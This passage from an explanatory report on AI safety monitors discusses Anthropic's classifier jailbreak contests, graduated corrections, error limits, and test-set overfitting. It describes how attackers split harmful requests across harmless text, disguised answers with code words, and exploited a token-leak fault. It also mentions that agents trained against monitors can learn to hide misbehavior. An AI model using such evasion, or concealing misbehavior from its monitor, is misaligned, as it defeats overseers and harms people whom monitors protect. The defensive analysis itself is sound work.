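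The improved method was clearly much better for ordinary users. The evidence that it protects against attacks is weaker, because nobody in the contest had designed an attack against the new version. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a classifier-guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

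The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), starts from two weaknesses that further testing had exposed. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer with code words. The earlier classifiers judged messages and answers separately, so each could seem harmless on its own.

The researchers therefore gave a single classifier the whole exchange. This increased compute use by half, so they first screened conversations with a classifier that needed less compute, and sent only the ones it flagged to the main classifier. Finally, they replaced the screening classifier with a probe of Claude's internal activity. When the probe flagged a conversation, they averaged its score with the main classifier's.

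| | Refusals in real traffic | Serious breaches found by testers | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate classifiers** | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 100 |
| **One classifier for the exchange** | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 |
| **Two stages** | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 |
| **Two stages with a probe** | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

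A serious breach here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight harmful questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

The drop in computing use is large and easy to verify. The evidence that protection improved at each step is weaker because it depends on very few breaches. Even if the final system were as weak as the oldest, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one breach in 198,000 attempts. Together, the three later systems had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate, which is better evidence that showing the classifier the whole exchange helped. The researchers also changed the questions and the testers' rewards between steps, which makes the comparison less exact.

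Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It also came from a classifier for chemical weapons only. In the paper's own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the last change raised them slightly.

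Averaging two scores worked here, although Raghav found no gain from requiring a probe and a text detector to agree. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe's scores correlated less with the main classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and the main classifier could make up for some of each other's mistakes. An average can also flag a case where one score is very high and the other is middling, which a rule requiring both to agree would miss.

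Some of the errors Anthropic found were outside the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak in the first contest exploited a software fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic would have missed this fault if it had tested the classifier alone. In the public test, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions.

### A sequence of corrections

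Graduated correction means matching the size of a change to the evidence of error. The steps below run from the narrowest change to the widest:

| Step | Trigger | Evidence needed | Test on unseen cases | Trial without effect on users | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single exception** | A harmless task keeps setting off the same alert | Someone who knows the task confirms that it is harmless | Similar but harmful actions still raise an alert | List what the exception would have let through last month | It expires on a set date |
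| **Changed rule or added context** | Several errors share a cause | Records that show the cause | New harmful and harmless cases of the same kind | Run the old and new rules side by side | Restore the old rule |
| **Moved threshold** | Too many alerts or misses, with no single cause | Both error rates and the number of alerts that staff can read | Newly labelled cases | Count the alerts that the new threshold would raise | Restore the old threshold if either error rate exceeds its limit |
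| **Second stage** | No threshold keeps both error rates within their limits | Signs that a slower or better-informed check could sort the alerts | Harmful cases, to count those that the second stage releases | Record the second stage's decisions without acting on them | Send all first-stage alerts to people |
| **Retraining or replacement** | Misses that the smaller changes can't fix, or a new agent model | Failures across several kinds of case | New attacks, together with all past failures | Run the new monitor silently beside the old one | Keep the old monitor ready to take over |
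| **Restriction of the monitored activity** | A serious miss, or no good evidence that the monitor works | Reasonable doubt | Staged cases that go through the whole system, before lifting the restriction | None, since a restriction affects users at once | Lift it in stages as the monitor passes its tests |

Each of these steps has a documented example. Claude Code users write allow-rules. Anthropic added context to auto mode's classifier after Apollo's tests. Sharma and colleagues moved thresholds, and Cunningham and colleagues added a second stage and trained new classifiers. OpenAI has restricted activity by pausing training. At many airports in the EU, a screener who scores too low on planted images must take more training and pass a test before returning to work.

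Silent trials have also been used in practice. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, where the monitor's decisions don't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The UK's aviation rules offer a model for trials that have to affect people. The government may allow a trial of a new screening method only if overall security doesn't suffer and the people affected know about it.

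The order of the steps, most of the triggers and the expiry dates are a synthesis of these cases, not a published standard. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

Suppose a nightly backup keeps setting off an alert about bulk copying. The company gives that one job a three-month exception. When four other teams ask for the same exception, the errors clearly share a cause, so the company gives the monitor a list of scheduled backups and deletes the exceptions. Continuing to add exceptions would have built up the sort of blind spots that *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes, and raising the alert threshold would have made the monitor miss some real thefts as well.

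This order is only a default, and a developer should go straight to the step that fits the cause. For example, auto mode's classifier didn't know who owned a computing job, and changing its threshold would not have supplied that information. Restriction comes last in the table because it affects the most people, but after a serious miss the developer should start with it while finding out what went wrong.

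All these steps change the monitor or the activity around it, not the agent's training, because training an agent against its monitor can teach the agent to hide misbehavior.

### Written limits and a schedule

A developer that waits for complaints will mostly correct false alarms, because those are the errors people complain about most. Sidhu and colleagues propose guidelines under which developers write down how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate, and record how many occur. Under these guidelines, developers should also recalibrate thresholds at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after a model update, a change to safety filters or a marked shift in the data. They should log each recalibration and check that it worked.

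The guidelines also require that any rule that suppresses alerts be open to audit and never hide severe alerts or new types of anomaly. At least for the most serious alerts, this would rule out the simple eight-hour mute that worked badly in hospitals.

These proposals come from a workshop paper and include no figures for acceptable error rates. The paper lists the balance between sensitivity and alert fatigue as an open problem. Recording false negatives is also difficult, because a developer can record only the misses it discovers. A limit on misses is therefore of little use without staged cases to measure them.

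Documented limits can also prevent unnecessary changes. If a monitor's true miss rate is 10% and the developer stages 100 harmful cases a month, the monitor will miss between 5 and 16 of them in about 95% of months. A developer who adjusted the threshold after every bad month would mostly be reacting to chance. If the developer acted only at 17 or more misses, false alarms about the monitor would be rare, and a doubling of the true miss rate to 20% would still trigger action in about four months out of five.

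### Whether loosening should need more evidence than tightening

A developer that loosens a monitor by mistake may not find out until something goes badly wrong, because the monitor will miss more and raise fewer alerts. If it tightens the monitor by mistake, users and reviewers will notice the extra false alarms within days. This difference is a good reason to require more evidence for loosening a monitor than for tightening it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same asymmetry for single alerts, since staff must pause unless they can show that the alert is false.

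The higher standard of evidence makes up for the developer knowing far less about the miss rate than about the false alarm rate, because harmful examples are much scarcer than harmless ones. If the developer knew both rates equally well, the higher standard would count the harm of a miss twice and make the monitor too strict, since the threshold in Elkan's rule already reflects how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

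A more serious objection is that tightening a monitor can also cause misses. Staff at the invented company would find far fewer harmful actions if they switched from Monitor B to the more sensitive Monitor A. If every incident leads to a stricter monitor and relaxing it takes months of study, alerts will pile up until people ignore them, as can happen with permission prompts.

So loosening a monitor should require more evidence about misses than tightening it, but tightening should require checks too. Before a developer lowers a threshold, it should check that someone has time to read the extra alerts or, if the monitor blocks actions by itself, that users can still work. In an emergency, the developer can tighten the monitor before doing these checks, provided that the change expires after a few weeks unless new evidence supports it. An expiry date would also stop the monitor from becoming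 stricter with every incident.

Airports need strong evidence before they act against a screener, because the person's job may be at stake. Taking a monitor out of service harms nobody in that way, though it may delay the work that depends on it. A developer can therefore act against a monitor on weaker evidence.

### Fitting the monitor to its last failure

Critics of repeated correction can argue that it prepares a monitor only for past attacks. On this view, the developer adds a rule after each incident, sees the monitor pass a test built from that incident, and wrongly concludes that the monitor has become safer.

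The criticism is fair when a correction is tested on the same case that prompted it. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by including 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers, they tested them only on attacks from people with no earlier attempts in the training data. This is a stricter test than holding back some attempts by the same people, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other.

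A rule that blocks one particular code word stops only that attack, but a classifier that sees both the question and the answer may catch code words that nobody has tried yet. Past failures still belong in the test set, because fixing one weakness can reopen another.

Unseen cases become less reliable as a test when a developer keeps using them to choose between versions of a monitor. Suppose that a developer tries 20 versions on the same 50 harmful cases, and that every version has a true miss rate of 20%. Each should miss about 10 of the 50, but the luckiest will probably miss 5 or fewer. The developer would pick that version and wrongly believe that it had halved the miss rate. To avoid this, the developer needs a final set of cases that played no part in the choice. It should also renew its test cases regularly. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its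 planted images every year.

A test set contains only attacks that somebody has thought of. Anthropic's classifiers stopped more than 95% of synthetic jailbreaks, yet participants in a public test got past them within a week. After a major correction, a developer therefore also needs to give new people enough time and money to try attacking the monitor.
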